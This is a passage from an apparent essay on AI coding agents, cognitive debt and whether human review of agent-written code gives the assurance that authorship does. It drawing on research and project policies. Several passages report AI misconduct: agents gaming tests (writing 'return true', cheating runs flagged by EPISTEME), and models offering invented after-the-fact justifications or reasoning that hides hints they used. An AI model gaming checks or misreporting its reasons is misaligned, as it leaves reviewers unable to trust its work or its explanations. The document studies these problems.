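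How newer models would change the results is hard to predict. Qwen3-32B failed to write a correct grade calculator in all ten trial attempts when it had only the task description, so participants had to get involved. An agent from late 2026 would very probably write it correctly the first time, which would give participants less reason to look at the code. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to cause a greater loss of learning for much the same reason. But Oertel and colleagues point out that a better model might write code closer to what people expect, which would make it easier to understand.

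### Understanding as a debt

Researchers increasingly call this kind of gap *cognitive debt*. In 1992 the programmer Ward Cunningham compared shipping immature code to borrowing money, since a team gets something working sooner but has more work to do later. Tavantzis and colleagues, quoted by Oertel and colleagues, apply the comparison to people, defining cognitive debt as the gap between how well a person or team understands software and how well they need to understand it for their present or future work.

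Others use the term differently. Margaret-Anne Storey's *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026) uses it for a team's loss of shared understanding of a system. Kosmyna and colleagues had earlier used it for a decline in mental engagement among people writing essays with ChatGPT. The two don't always occur together. An excellent programmer who has never opened the shop's refund code has a debt in Storey's sense but has lost no skill, and a beginner with little skill may know one small program perfectly.

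Under the definition by Tavantzis and colleagues, the size of a team's debt depends on what the team will have to do. Nobody needs to understand a script that converts one file and is then deleted. Someone does need to understand the shop's refund code, but nobody can say how well until they know what the owner will want next spring. This differs from financial debt, where borrowers normally know how much they owe. The debt in the mutation experiment was small, and the understanding was needed within the hour, so the experiment is weak evidence of how much debt a team would have after three years.

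Ginac (2026), in *Epistemological Debt*, counts as debt only what nobody on a team can explain. If one person understands refunds, the team has no debt there, however little the others know. Ginac argues that this debt can build up in two ways. People new to a system may accept an agent's changes without ever forming a theory of the system, in Naur's sense. People who already have a theory may stop working out changes themselves, so that the program gradually stops matching what they know.

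Ginac illustrates the second with an engineer who designed how a payment service retries failed payments. Each payment has a key, and her code blocks a second charge with the same key. Over six months, an agent reworks the retry code. She reviews and approves every change, and all the tests pass. Then customers report being charged twice. She goes straight to the check she designed and finds that it still works. One of the changes had moved the step that creates the key, so each retry now gets a new key and looks like a new payment. She still remembers how she designed the program, but it no longer works that way.

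Ginac's story is an invented illustration. Colleagues' changes have always made programmers' knowledge out of date in this way, so only the speed would be new. Ginac's explanation is that reviewing a change is not the same as deriving it. The mutation experiment supports this only in part, since people who had prompted for code, judged it and integrated it knew less about it than authors but far more than strangers. It didn't test anyone on a long series of approved edits. Ginac proposes comparing how quickly the same engineers diagnose failures in code they worked out themselves and in code that changed without them, but has not run the study.

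### What authors forget

All five experiments tested people within a few hours of their work, when an author's memory of the code is near its best. If memory explains most of the authors' advantage in finding mutations, much of that advantage should fade. After a year, the person who wrote a method and the person who had AI write it might know its details almost equally well.

There is little direct evidence on how fast this happens. Krüger and colleagues have studied how developers' familiarity with their own systems changes over time. According to Oertel and colleagues, this work mostly relied on developers' ratings of their own knowledge, although Krüger and Hebig also asked them questions about the systems in one study. Ratings are a doubtful measure of forgetting, because someone who no longer remembers why the order-averaging program counts records may also have forgotten that there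 was a reason.

Authors are likely to forget some things sooner than others. The author in that example had forgotten every detail of the code but still remembered what the sales department had agreed to do. A person who asked an agent for the same program could remember that too, because it was part of the request, but not why the agent chose one design over another, because they never knew. If authors have a lasting advantage, it is probably in remembering why they chose a design, but none of the experiments waited long enough to test this.

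### Whether people who stop writing get worse at reading

Losing the ability to understand programs is more serious than failing to understand one program. The Trio study does not show that AI makes programmers slower or dumber, although the sceptical blogger Sean Goedecke notes in *How does AI impact skill formation?* that people treated it as proof of both. The AI group was not slower, and an hour with an unfamiliar library can show that people learned less, but not that they lost anything they already knew.

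Evidence from longer studies is weaker in other ways. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites a ten-week study by Jošt and colleagues of 32 undergraduates learning React, a tool for building websites. Students who relied more on AI acquired less skill, but this may be because weaker students ask AI for more help. A study by Poitras and colleagues, cited by Shen and Tamkin, found that students with less coding proficiency were more likely to do so.

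In the mutation experiment, people who rated themselves as more practised with AI chats took longer to find faults in the code they had produced with one. Their skills might have declined, or they might delegate more and look at the code less. The evidence is weak, because the researchers had not planned this analysis and, across all three kinds of code, found no clear effect of such practice.

Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, treats it as an open question whether AI erodes the skills of elite programmers. Yao distinguishes programmers who use AI instead of practising from those who use it to practise faster. An average across both groups could hide a large loss in one and a gain in the other.

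In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote that the people then supervising automated plants had once run them by hand, and that later operators could not be expected to have the same skills. Most experienced reviewers of AI-written code are like those first supervisors, because they learned to read programs during years of writing them.

A loss of skill matters only if people still need the skill. Most programmers can't read the machine code that compilers produce, and this seldom causes trouble. But the game study suggests how a team could lose the ability to understand its own code without anyone noticing. With the agent, students who knew little about web programming produced first versions about as good as those of students who knew a lot, but understood their versions less well. A manager who looked only at the finished games couldn't have seen this difference.

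None of these studies shows whether programmers who already read code well keep that skill after they stop writing code. Ginac lists the decline of unused knowledge among the hypotheses still to be tested. To find out, researchers would need to test programmers' reading before they hand the writing over to agents and again a year or more later, and compare them with similar programmers who keep writing code.

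## Whether the AI can supply the reasons behind its code

A reviewer who can't see why a colleague wrote a piece of code can ask them. The colleague may remember a simpler design that failed, or what the sales department insisted on. An AI agent will also answer, and faster than most colleagues. How useful its answer is depends on where the answer came from and what the reviewer can do with it.

### Programs that nobody has known

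In Naur's terms, a program is alive while a team that has its theory controls the changes to it, and it dies when that team breaks up. A dead program can keep running and producing useful results for years. Its death shows only when somebody asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. Reviving the program means rebuilding its theory in a new team, which Naur says is "strictly impossible" from the documentation alone. New programmers have to work alongside people who already have the theory, much as a music student needs a teacher.

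Naur almost immediately weakens the claim that revival is impossible, adding that it is costly at best and may produce a theory that differs from the original and doesn't quite fit the code. That suggests people can revive a theory, though badly. Naur advises throwing the old program away and letting the new team solve the problem afresh, probably at no greater cost.

CodeUtopia's *In defense of understanding the theory of the program* (2026) quotes the blogger Sean Goedecke, who thinks Naur is "dead wrong" about this because companies revive abandoned systems all the time and can't rewrite the very large ones. CodeUtopia replies that Naur never denied that people can learn how an unfamiliar codebase works. But the code doesn't contain the thinking that led to it, so they form their own theory of the program instead of recovering the original. This reading makes Naur's claim more plausible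 and much less alarming.

An agent's program doesn't fit this life history. If no person ever had its theory, it was never alive in Naur's sense, and a new team has no original theory to recover. The team still has to build a first theory around code that already exists. Naur calls that kind of work difficult and frustrating, because the programmer feels torn between loyalty to the text, including its obscurities, and the theory they are forming. The advice to start again doesn't help much, because it relied on the new team forming a theory by solving the problem. An agent can rewrite the shop's delivery code in minutes, but afterwards nobody knows the new version any better than the old one.

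Almost every program has more human thought behind it than this. The shop's owner knows why delivery should be free on large orders. But nobody at the shop knows why the agent put the change in a function that refunds also use instead of in the checkout page. Only the agent could have held that part of the theory, if anything did.

### Three views of what an agent has

On one view, agents have no theory at all and only produce plausible text. Chacón Sartori (2025), in *Architectures of Error*, takes this view, using the philosopher Daniel Dennett's phrase "competence without comprehension". The argument is roughly:

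1. A language model writes code by predicting what is statistically likely to come next, given its training data.
2. A system can do this without knowing why the code works.
3. So the model doesn't know why its code works.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because the second premise is only that the knowledge isn't needed. Dennett's idea also applies to people. Complex abilities can come from layers of simple mechanisms that comprehend nothing, and brain cells presumably comprehend nothing. If understanding a program consists of abilities, we have to test an agent to find out whether it has them.

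In *A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents*, Burke (2026) makes a version of this argument that is tied more closely to Naur. A model doesn't change while a programmer works with it, so on Naur's view it cannot learn the theory of the program, and the programmer has to hold all of it. This is a good reason to doubt that a model keeps a theory from one job to the next, but it doesn't settle whether the model forms one during a job.

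In *Programming (with AI agents) as theory building*, Goedecke says that agents do form theories and that anyone can watch them do it, because their logs are full of guesses about how a system works, followed by attempts to confirm or refute them. Goedecke often races agents to find a bug, sometimes loses, and doesn't believe anybody can debug a million lines of code without a theory. But agents can't retain their theories, so they have to start over each session.

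Goedecke's experience with agents suggests that these theories are often poor. About 80% of the agents' attempts fail at a glance to match Goedecke's mental model of the system, and only about 10% end up in a pull request. These figures support Goedecke's point that the human's theory still matters, but they also show how often the agent's theory lacked something the human's had. They are one programmer's estimates, based on models that are no longer the best.

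A third view is that written records can carry much more of a theory than Naur allowed. In *Holding A Theory*, codepoetics argues that a theory is spread across people, documents, source files and running systems, and that a program transmits part of it. On this account, language models lack a theory of the program but are unusually good at following the traces of one. codepoetics also offers a different reading of Naur's compiler story, in which Group B had documentation describing the facilities it ignored but lacked a sense of which parts mattered for the job. A better guide might have supplied that.

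This reading of the story is plausible and has a respectable precedent. Burke notes that the computer scientist Donald Knuth thought well-written prose was a very effective way to convey the theory of a program, and built tools for writing code and an explanatory essay together. Burke's own tool does something similar for agents, but it has not yet been evaluated in an experiment.

Monperrus (2026), in *Knowledge as Code*, trusts code more than prose because a machine can check code. In one example, a program that calculates radiation doses contains a number measured from the treatment machine's beam and a test that repeats the measurement. If the machine drifts, the test fails, whereas a sentence in a manual would become false without warning. The shop could write a similar test to record that a customer who returns a £20 jumper from a £60 order gets £15.01, but the test would not record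 whether anybody intended that refund.

### How well agents understand unfamiliar code

Balepur, Tomlinson and Schnabel (2026), in *Code Understanding Is a Bottleneck for Coding Agents*, tested agents on code that no model could have seen before. They generated 6,840 editing tasks on artificial programs made of small functions that call one another. The tasks included deleting every function the program never uses and passing a new value down a chain of calls. The researchers varied the size of the tasks, for instance by raising the number of functions to edit from 5 to 200.

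Eight language models without tools did worse as the tasks grew. Six agents, which could search and run code, scored close to perfect on nearly everything. The agents used GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 Mini, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7. Most did worse only when a task came with 200 separate instructions. The agents often wrote a short script to do the work, and a script can find unused functions without any information about what the functions are for.

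So the researchers devised a task that is harder to hand to a script. The agent received two pieces of code that made the same calculation except in a few lines, and had to move everything they shared into one place. Here is a much smaller example:

```
# Version A          # Version B
x = 3 * a            q = a + a + a
y = x + b            r = b + q
return y - 4         return r - 5
```

The first two lines of each version do the same thing under different names, and only the last lines differ. Accuracy fell as the two pieces grew from 5 lines each to 200, and most of the models without tools scored below 50% at every size. Yet the agents preserved the code's behaviour in over 90% of cases. They usually failed because they didn't recognise that two passages were equivalent, and so left too much code separate. Most of this work would have passed tests of the program's output, as group B's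 patches might have.

Accuracy rose more when the researchers stopped renaming the variables than when they removed any other disguise. Agents may therefore rely heavily on names to work out what code does. This usually helps, since good names are one way programmers pass information to each other. It would help less with the shop's code, where a function called `delivery_charge` also decides how much customers get back.

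The experiment didn't test people, who would surely find 200 lines of disguised arithmetic hard too. Part of the difficulty was knowing when to stop looking, because the agents did much better when told that exactly one line differed. Opus 4.7 handled 50-line pieces almost without error, and newer models may handle 200 lines. The variables also don't represent anything real, such as customers or refunds, so the task can't show whether an agent can relate a program to the world, the first of Naur's three abilities.

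The evidence from real projects is weaker than the paper's title suggests. On SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of real software issues, success correlated at −0.200 with how often an agent read or analysed code and at −0.159 with how many lines it edited. Both correlations are small, and they are negative because agents do more of everything on hard tasks. When Balepur and colleagues accounted for differences between models, the total amount of text an agent produced predicted failure better than either measure.

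### Building on what an earlier session left

If agents lose their theories between sessions, the loss should show when they return to code they wrote earlier. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, used 100 sequences of three successive changes from 50 Python projects. Five coding systems, each with two models, made the second and third changes twice, once starting from the human developers' earlier work and once from their own. Every task began in a fresh session, with only the code carried over.

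| | From developers' code | From the agent's own code |
|---|---|---|
| Later tasks finished with all earlier tests still passing | 33.6% | 19.6% |
| The same, where the agent's earlier code had passed its tests | 54.3% | 56.6% |
| The same, where it had already failed some | 23.7% | 1.9% |

Agents almost never repaired faults they inherited, though nobody asked them to and they couldn't see the tests. In one case, an agent split text incorrectly in its first change, then reused the faulty logic in its second. When it started from the developers' version instead, it got the second change right. An agent in a new session evidently can't always tell whether something in the code is a mistake or a deliberate choice.

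Once the inherited code passed its tests, the agents did as well with their own code as with the developers'. Pan and colleagues conclude that the harm comes from failing tests, not from code that is harder to build on. But the agents lacked the theory behind both kinds of code, so the experiment doesn't show that losing the theory is harmless, or measure how much an agent would gain by keeping it.

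Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) got less encouraging results in an earlier experiment, *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* They removed the contents of functions in real projects, had agents rewrite them, and then gave agents a further task on either the rewritten or the original version. Although both versions passed the existing tests, agents did worse on agent-written code in 12 of 16 comparisons, by up to 13.1 percentage points. Standard measures of complexity mostly didn't explain the gap. The clearest clues were small differences in how the code checked its inputs and handled errors. The experiment used older models than Pan and colleagues did, which may account for some of the disagreement.

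Neither experiment provides much evidence about very large systems. Half the projects in the newer one had fewer than about 1,750 lines of Python, which an AI can read from scratch in one session. A theory of the program matters more when there is too much code to read.

Written records ought to help an AI supply the reasons behind its code, but existing records are a poor test of this. Many projects now keep a context file, a page of instructions that an agent reads before starting. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) cites one study of such rules in which 74% gave no reason, and another that used the term "context rot" for the tendency of these files to go out of date. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) found no detectable gain in correctness from ordinary context files in three Python projects, though it couldn't rule out a gain of several points. Rules without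 reasons leave out most of what Naur meant by a theory, so this result isn't strong evidence against better records.

*Reproducibility in the Age of Agentic AI* (2026) recommends logging each decision with its context, alternatives and consequences, and says that research software rarely has such a log. For the shop, a single entry might have been enough: "Refunds use this function to work out what to take back." An agent could write such entries as it works, but readers would still have to decide whether to believe the reasons it gives.

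### Reports and later justifications

Suppose the reviewer notices the `>=` in the shop's delivery rule and asks the agent why it is there. The agent answers that shops usually let an order of exactly £50 qualify. This answer might be a *report*, meaning that a consideration like this led the agent to write `>=`. Or it might be a *later justification*, meaning that the agent looks at the line now and produces a reason that would support it.

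In experiments that the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, people confidently gave reasons for their choices that demonstrably had not caused them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) mentions these experiments in a survey of similar findings about AI. When researchers planted hints about an answer in a prompt, models used the hints, but their written reasoning mentioned them in only a minority of cases.

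Some evidence suggests that models have special access to their own workings. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) cites work in which models trained to predict their own behaviour did so better than other models could. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also cites a failure, in which models were no better at judging the setting that controls the randomness of their own output than at judging another model's. It concludes that models have this access for some tasks under favourable conditions, but that people can't rely on it.

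A reviewer can often tell whether a coding agent is reporting its original reasons or justifying the code afterward, without any theory of introspection. If the reviewer asks in a new session and the agent has no log of the old one, the agent has to infer the reasons from the code, as any new reader would. Its answer can only be a later justification, even if it sounds like a memory.

Like Spinellis, Chacón Sartori thinks that people's and models' mistakes have different causes, which is a further reason for caution. A model's mistakes come from patterns in its training data. If a faulty script had replaced one language's printing command with another's throughout that data, the model would keep making the same substitution without detecting the error. When a colleague explains a mistake by saying "I read 'over' as 'at least'", that is probably the cause, and the team can look for other places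 where the colleague misread a rule in the same way, but an agent can write the same sentence when the cause was something else.

Chacón Sartori also argues that people can recognise their own mistakes, while a model needs someone else to define what counts as a mistake. This contrast seems too sharp, since agents now find many of their own errors by running code. The argument better fits the agent that reused its faulty text-splitting, because no failing test revealed the error.

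For many purposes, a reviewer doesn't need to know whether the reason an AI gives for its code is the real one. The owner asked for free delivery on orders *over* £50, so what other shops do is a bad reason for using `>=`, whether or not it was the AI's real reason. *Abductive Vibe Coding* (2026) builds on this with a method in which an agent has to break its case for a program into claims that somebody can check. In one example, a program must not produce accusatory language. The agent lists every phrase the program can print, a tool confirms from the code that the list is complete, and a person reads the phrases without needing to know what the agent was thinking when it wrote them.

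The difference matters when a reviewer asks what happened. A plausible answer isn't enough when the question is whether the agent checked what else uses a function, or whether it was cheating when it disabled a test. For such questions, a record made at the time is better than an explanation made afterwards. *EPISTEME* (2026) describes a system that refuses to run an agent's command until the agent has declared its reason. In trials on a benchmark for catching agents that game their tests, the resulting journal exposed 44 of 49 such runs. A model still wrote the declarations, but a reviewer can compare each one with the command that followed. The agent's full reasoning is less convenient. In *Useful but Unwieldy* (Catalan, Dizon and colleagues, 2026), engineers said it was often too long, or read as if the agent was talking to itself.

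Invented reasons are most dangerous when they concern the outside world. The shop's program might wait 30 seconds before retrying a card payment, and the agent might say this is because the bank rejects faster retries. The reviewer could ring the bank to check. If nobody does, and there is no such rule, programmers may leave the delay alone for years because they believe there is one. A human author might have said "I just picked 30", which is a poor justification but tells programmers that they can change the number.

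The shop's refunds are an example of this. If a reviewer asks an agent why the customer with the jumper loses £4.99, it can make a sensible business case for charging delivery on what is now a £40 order. But nobody decided on that policy, so the accurate answer is that there was no reason. A reviewer who hears the business case instead may wrongly conclude that the charge was intended.

### Being told

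Some philosophers think that even if the agent's answers are all true, the reviewer can't get understanding from them. Alison Hills says that understanding why something is so relates to testimony differently than knowing why does. According to Linda Zagzebski, people have to reach understanding with their own minds, and a good teacher can at most recreate the conditions for it. Duncan Pritchard doesn't explicitly argue for this view, but one of his examples supports it. A father tells his young son that their house burned down because of faulty wiring. The boy has no idea how wiring could start a fire, so he knows the cause without understanding why the house burned down.

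Paulina Sliwa disagrees, as does Boyd in *Testifying Understanding*. Boyd accepts that understanding requires grasping how things are connected, and that nobody can do this for someone else. But some explanations are so easy that anyone who follows the words has already grasped the connection. Others are easy for a particular person because of what they already know. A baseball fan who hears that a pitcher deliberately let a strong hitter walk to first base because the next hitter was weak will understand at once. The boy in Pritchard's case lacks the background knowledge that an electrician would have.

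Hills could reply that the fan did the grasping, even if quickly, and the speaker only supplied the materials. The dispute then seems to be about who deserves the credit, which a software team can leave open. The team needs to know whether the reviewer can now do things they couldn't do before.

Suppose a customer places a £60 order for a £20 jumper, £5 socks and £35 boots. A reviewer who has never seen the refund code asks the agent what happens if the customer returns the jumper. The agent correctly answers that the refund is £15.01 and explains that the program deducts the £4.99 increase in the delivery charge. The reviewer can repeat this and explain it to a colleague.

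A week later the same customer returns the socks. How much do they get back?

The reviewer can't say, because the answer depends on which earlier charge the program uses to measure the increase. If it recorded the new charge of £4.99 after the first return, there is no further increase and the customer gets £5. If it still compares with the original charge of zero, it deducts £4.99 again and the customer gets a penny. The agent's first answer fits both outcomes. In terms of Hills's list, the reviewer can follow the explanation and restate it, but can't apply it to a similar case.

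A maintainer who knows the refund code would be in Boyd's position. If she were told only that orders of £50 or more now ship free, she could work out both refunds herself. Being told something can complete an understanding that a person mostly has already, as often happens when colleagues who share a codebase answer each other's questions. Being told does much less for a reviewer who relies on the agent because they don't know the code.

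The reviewer could also ask about the socks, and the agent would probably get that right, but the reviewer would have to think of asking. A good explanation of the jumper might make this less likely, since programmers in the experiment on assertions became slightly more confident when a comment left something out. Group A did better by pointing out problems that group B hadn't asked about.

An agent could try to do the same, or it could ask the reviewer the questions. It might describe the socks, wait for a prediction, and then run the code. Naur thought the most important part of learning a program was doing relevant work supervised by people who had the theory. Here, the reviewer can use the program's output to correct their mistakes, so they don't have to trust the agent's account. If the program refunds a penny, they will see it and can ask the owner what the customer should have got.

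## Whether review gives as much assurance as authorship

A reviewer might read an agent's change closely, ask about the odd parts, predict a few results and run the code to check them. It is tempting to say that this person now has as much reason to rely on the code as if they had written it. The argument for this view goes:

1. An author's assurance comes from knowing what the code is for, which alternatives they rejected, and what mistakes they made on the way.
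2. A careful reviewer can recover whatever matters of this.
3. Whatever the reviewer doesn't recover has no bearing on whether the code works.
4. So careful review gives as much assurance as authorship.

Suppose the online shop has one jumper left. When a customer starts to pay for it, the program puts it on hold so that nobody else can buy it. Every minute, this function releases the holds that customers have abandoned:

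```
def release_old_holds(now):
    for hold in list(holds):
        if now - hold.started > 20 * MINUTES and not hold.awaiting_bank:
            release(hold)
```

A programmer called Meera wrote it by hand. Her first version released every hold after 20 minutes. In a trial, a bank took 25 minutes to confirm a payment, and by then the program had sold the jumper to somebody else. Meera considered making all holds last an hour, but abandoned payments would then make popular items look sold out. So she added the check on `awaiting_bank`, which is the only trace of this history in the code.

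### Four kinds of confidence

The argument holds for ordinary orders. Either the customer gives up and the jumper goes back on sale, or the bank confirms the payment promptly and the shop sends the jumper. A reviewer can run both cases, and Meera's memories don't change what the program does. Her confidence about these cases should also come from running them.

Unexpected inputs are harder. If a bank's reply never arrives, `awaiting_bank` stays true, the hold never ends, and the shop can't sell the jumper. Meera has seen one reply come late, so she has a reason to wonder whether one could be lost. A reviewer would have to think of this from general knowledge of payments, and some would. Meera might also miss it, because she has already dealt with the bank once and moved on. Authors seem to have an advantage in finding faults like the ones they ran into, but not necessarily others.

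If an agent wrote the function, it may have run into the same late reply, but a reviewer who reads only the diff won't see the log that recorded it. Or the agent may have added the check because similar programs have one. In that case the agent never had the problem itself, and the reviewer has to work out alone why a bank might be slow.

Reviewers can get some experience of their own by using the program. In *How much code should you review?* (2026), a developer describes finding several subtle faults in AI-written code, including login code that never checked whether the user was logged in. The developer found them by skimming, asking the AI for explanations and experimenting, and found none by reading alone.

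The author has a clearer advantage in diagnosing failures. Suppose that months later, the website lists the jumper as sold out while it is still on the shelf. If Meera remembers the function, she will first look for holds that are waiting for a bank. Someone who approved it among hundreds of other changes will probably have to start by searching. An agent can search too, and may find the cause in minutes, so Meera's head start matters less than it used to. Remembering the code helps most when the agent's first explanation is wrong and somebody has to notice.

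A team can sometimes get a site working again without diagnosing the problem, by rolling back to the previous version of the program. But rolling back wouldn't free the jumper, because no recent change caused the problem.

The argument fails when the code is later modified, because its third premise is plausible only if "works" means "works today". Suppose someone asks an agent to simplify the function next year, and it removes the check on `awaiting_bank`. All the tests pass, because nobody wrote one for slow banks. The reviewer sees a tidy diff and accepts it, and the shop goes back to selling the same jumper twice. Meera would have objected, because she had already tried that version and rejected it. Knowing about the rejected design matters a great deal for keeping the code working, even though it had no bearing on whether the code worked on the day she finished it.

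Meera could have closed this gap with a test in which the bank replies after 25 minutes. A reviewer could have asked for one, because every condition with no obvious purpose needs a test that fails without it. That rule is good practice whoever wrote the code, but a reviewer can't ask for tests of problems they have never heard of. And if Meera leaves the shop without writing anything down, her colleagues will be no better off than if an agent had written the function.

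### Counting the people

People who defend review often compare an agent's change with a colleague's. Nobody insists on having written a colleague's code before accepting it, so why insist with an agent? The reviewer does much the same work in both cases, but the team ends up with different amounts of human knowledge:

| How the change was made | People who have worked through it |
|---|---|
| A person wrote it and nobody reviewed it | 1 |
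| A person wrote it and a colleague reviewed it | 2 |
| An agent wrote it and one person reviewed it | 1 |
| An agent wrote it, and the person who requested it and a colleague both reviewed it | 2 |
| An agent wrote it and other agents reviewed it | 0 |

So an agent's change that one person has read should be compared with a colleague's change that nobody reviewed, which many teams would not allow into their product. Even this comparison overrates the agent's change, since reading code usually involves less work on the problem than writing it.

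The team behind Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is reducing how many people are involved in merging a change. Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, written with Addy Osmani and Morgan Westlee Lunt, says the goal is for most changes to merge with at most one human involved, who can be the author. A classifier decides whether each change needs approval from nobody, one person or two. The growing volume of changes puts pressure on reviewers. In Anthropic's main codebase, which is separate from Claude Code's, the number of changes landing each day rose from about 2,500 in May to more than 30,000 in September.

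The Claude Code team says nobody keeps a complete mental model of its codebase, which was already true of most large programs (InfoQ, *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code*, 2026).

From June to September, the number of changes merged into Claude Code more than doubled, while the share that the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. If the figures were exactly double and 40%, the team reverted about a fifth more changes in total (2 × 0.6 = 1.2). Better models may explain part of the drop in the share, and reverts count only faults that somebody noticed. The figures also come from the company that makes the product. Still, they are evidence that less human reading need not lead to more visible breakage.

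### What a second check adds

The number of checks matters but isn't enough on its own, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a team receives 1,000 changes, 200 of them with a serious fault. A check catches 60% of the faulty changes and never rejects a sound one, and the team drops whatever it rejects. After one check, the team has accepted 880 changes, of which 80, or 9.1%, are faulty.

A second check that catches 60% of the remaining faults leaves 32 among 832, or 3.8%. But if the second check misses exactly the same faults as the first, it leaves all 80, and the share is still 9.1%. In general, if f is the share of changes with a fault and m is the share of those faults that every check misses, the faulty share of accepted changes is

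fm / (1 − f + fm)

In this example f is 0.2, and m is 0.4 with one check and 0.16 with two independent ones.

Real checks usually fall somewhere in between, even if the reviewers never speak to each other, because some faults are harder for everyone to see. Suppose half the faults are obvious, so that each reader catches 90% of them, and half are subtle, so that each reader catches 30%. One reader still catches 60% overall. Two readers miss 1 of the 100 obvious faults and 49 of the 100 subtle ones:

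| Checks | Faulty changes accepted | All changes accepted | Faulty share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 1,000 | 20% |
| One | 80 | 880 | 9.1% |
| Two, fully independent | 32 | 832 | 3.8% |
| Two, with half the faults subtle | 50 | 850 | 5.9% |
| Two that miss the same faults | 80 | 880 | 9.1% |

Using two people therefore doesn't guarantee the 3.8% figure. Almost every uninstructed reviewer in the security experiment overlooked the leaked data, so a second such reviewer would have added very little.

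How often the author makes mistakes also matters. If only 9.1% of an agent's changes were faulty before review, a single check would bring the share down to 3.8%, the same as two independent checks on the worse code. But agents may not be that much better than people. In a study of 470 open-source pull requests from December 2025, which Osmani cites, changes written with AI had about 1.7 times as many issues as purely human ones. Agents have improved a lot since then, though, and the study came from CodeRabbit, the vendor that sponsored the LeadDev survey.

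An agent that reviews its own change in the same session is likely to repeat its misunderstandings, as a human author would. Starting a new session removes the influence of its earlier reasoning but doesn't change its training. Running the code is a more independent check, even if the agent does it, because the computer determines the output. But if the agent also wrote the expected answer, running the code may not reveal a misunderstanding.

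Some evidence suggests that copies of one model share blind spots. *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026) replayed real changes from a working codebase. On one change, Claude Opus failed the same two tests in all four runs, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon passed them every time. On another change, no model from any company passed. The paper also covers 51 reviews in which a different company's model examined a change that Claude had already reviewed. In 45 of them, the second model found at least one fault that Claude then accepted as real, and in 29 it found a serious one, such as a refund counted twice after a payment service timed out.

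These are one developer's logs, and the serious faults came from only about ten changes. A few of the faults were in commits made after Claude's review, so Claude couldn't have caught them. paddo reports no comparison with a second review by Claude, which might have found some of the same faults. The logs suggest that a second model is worth trying, but they can't show how much of the benefit came from using a different model rather than from reviewing the code again.

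In the Claude Code process, several agents look for bugs and others vote on each finding. Voting can remove false alarms, but it can't catch a bug that no agent raised. *The Code Nobody Reads* (Osmani, 2026) reports that Anthropic's engineers mark less than 1% of the automated reviewer's findings as incorrect. That is a low rate of false alarms, but it doesn't measure how many bugs the reviewer misses.

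### Rules that make people answer for code

Some large open-source projects have responded by requiring contributors to understand what they submit. LLVM, which makes tools for building compilers, lets contributors use any AI tool, but they must read and review everything it generates before asking anyone else to look at it. The contributor counts as the author, is fully accountable, and should be able to answer questions during review. Two people, the contributor and the reviewer, therefore read the code again, as they did before AI tools, although neither of them wrote it.

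LLVM justifies its policy mainly as fairness to reviewers, whose time is scarce. Someone who submits unread output leaves others to check it. The policy also bans agents that act in the project's online spaces without human approval. But good evidence counts in a contribution's favor, and one of the policy's examples of an acceptable contribution is a pull request with a machine-generated proof.

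The Linux kernel's documentation has similar rules. *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* tells contributors not to submit anything they can't understand and defend, and to expect more scrutiny when a tool generated more of the submission. Maintainers may ask for a fuller explanation to check that the submitter knows how the code works. *AI Coding Assistants* requires a human to review all AI-generated code and take full responsibility for it, and it bars AI agents from adding the line that certifies a contribution.

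The kernel's developers had less success with a rule asking people to add an "Assisted-by" tag to changes made with AI. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that only about 10% of 18,533 recent changes had the tag, though developers believed AI use was much more common. Posch's *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (2026) says the maintainers decided to drop the rule. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, argued that what matters is whether developers understand what they are doing, whatever tools they use.

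A requirement to understand the code is also hard to enforce, since submitters can falsely claim to understand it as easily as they can leave out a tag. But a maintainer can test the claim with questions, and LLVM discourages submitters from passing the maintainer's feedback to an AI.

Both projects also keep some work for people even when an agent could do it well. LLVM forbids the use of AI on issues labelled as good for beginners. The Russian-language report *В drivers/staging ядра Linux перестанут принимать созданные LLM патчи* (2026) says that Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel maintainer, announced in August 2026 that he would reject AI-generated patches to `drivers/staging`, apart from fixes for confirmed security flaws. That area has plenty of simple tasks for newcomers to learn from. The projects have these rules because they will need reviewers in ten years' time and expect them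 to come from today's beginners.

Making someone responsible for code gives them a reason to check it, but not the knowledge or time to do so. Osmani describes a post by an engineer two weeks into a job at a large company, who spent whole days pressing enter to accept code that nobody read. The company could hold that engineer responsible for every change, but this would not make customers any safer. An approval is good evidence about code only if the reviewer could have found a reason to reject it and was free to do so.

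### Shipping code unread

Others think people can stop reading the code altogether. William Martin, a developer who reviewed code by hand for years, now starts from the rule that he won't read any of it. In *Human PR Review Is Next*, Martin (2026) says this "isn't safe" but accepts the risk for the sake of speed. In his process, automatic rules block common AI mistakes, such as duplicated code and bogus tests. Several different models then review the code, some of them given only part of the material, and monitoring is supposed to catch problems after release.

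Martin still writes the requirements and tries out the finished product. For a service that reports live American football scores, this means asking whether the scores match the games, whether replies arrive within 200 milliseconds, and whether passwords leak into the logs. An agent writes the tests, and Martin doesn't read those line by line either.

This is a reasonable way to check expected inputs, and the checker is independent of the agent. It is weaker for everything else. Martin points out that different models can all reach the same wrong result if the specification is wrong. A shop owner who tried the new delivery charge would see it work and might never think to test returning a jumper. Martin also admits that passing every check means only that there is nothing *known* to fix.

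StrongDM, which makes software for controlling who can access a company's systems, has gone further and forbidden the humans on its AI team to write or review code. The company's co-founder describes this approach in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026). At first the agents cheated, for instance by writing `return true` to pass a narrow test. The team responded by writing *scenarios*, which describe what a user wants to do from start to finish, and often storing them outside the codebase so that the agents couldn't see them.

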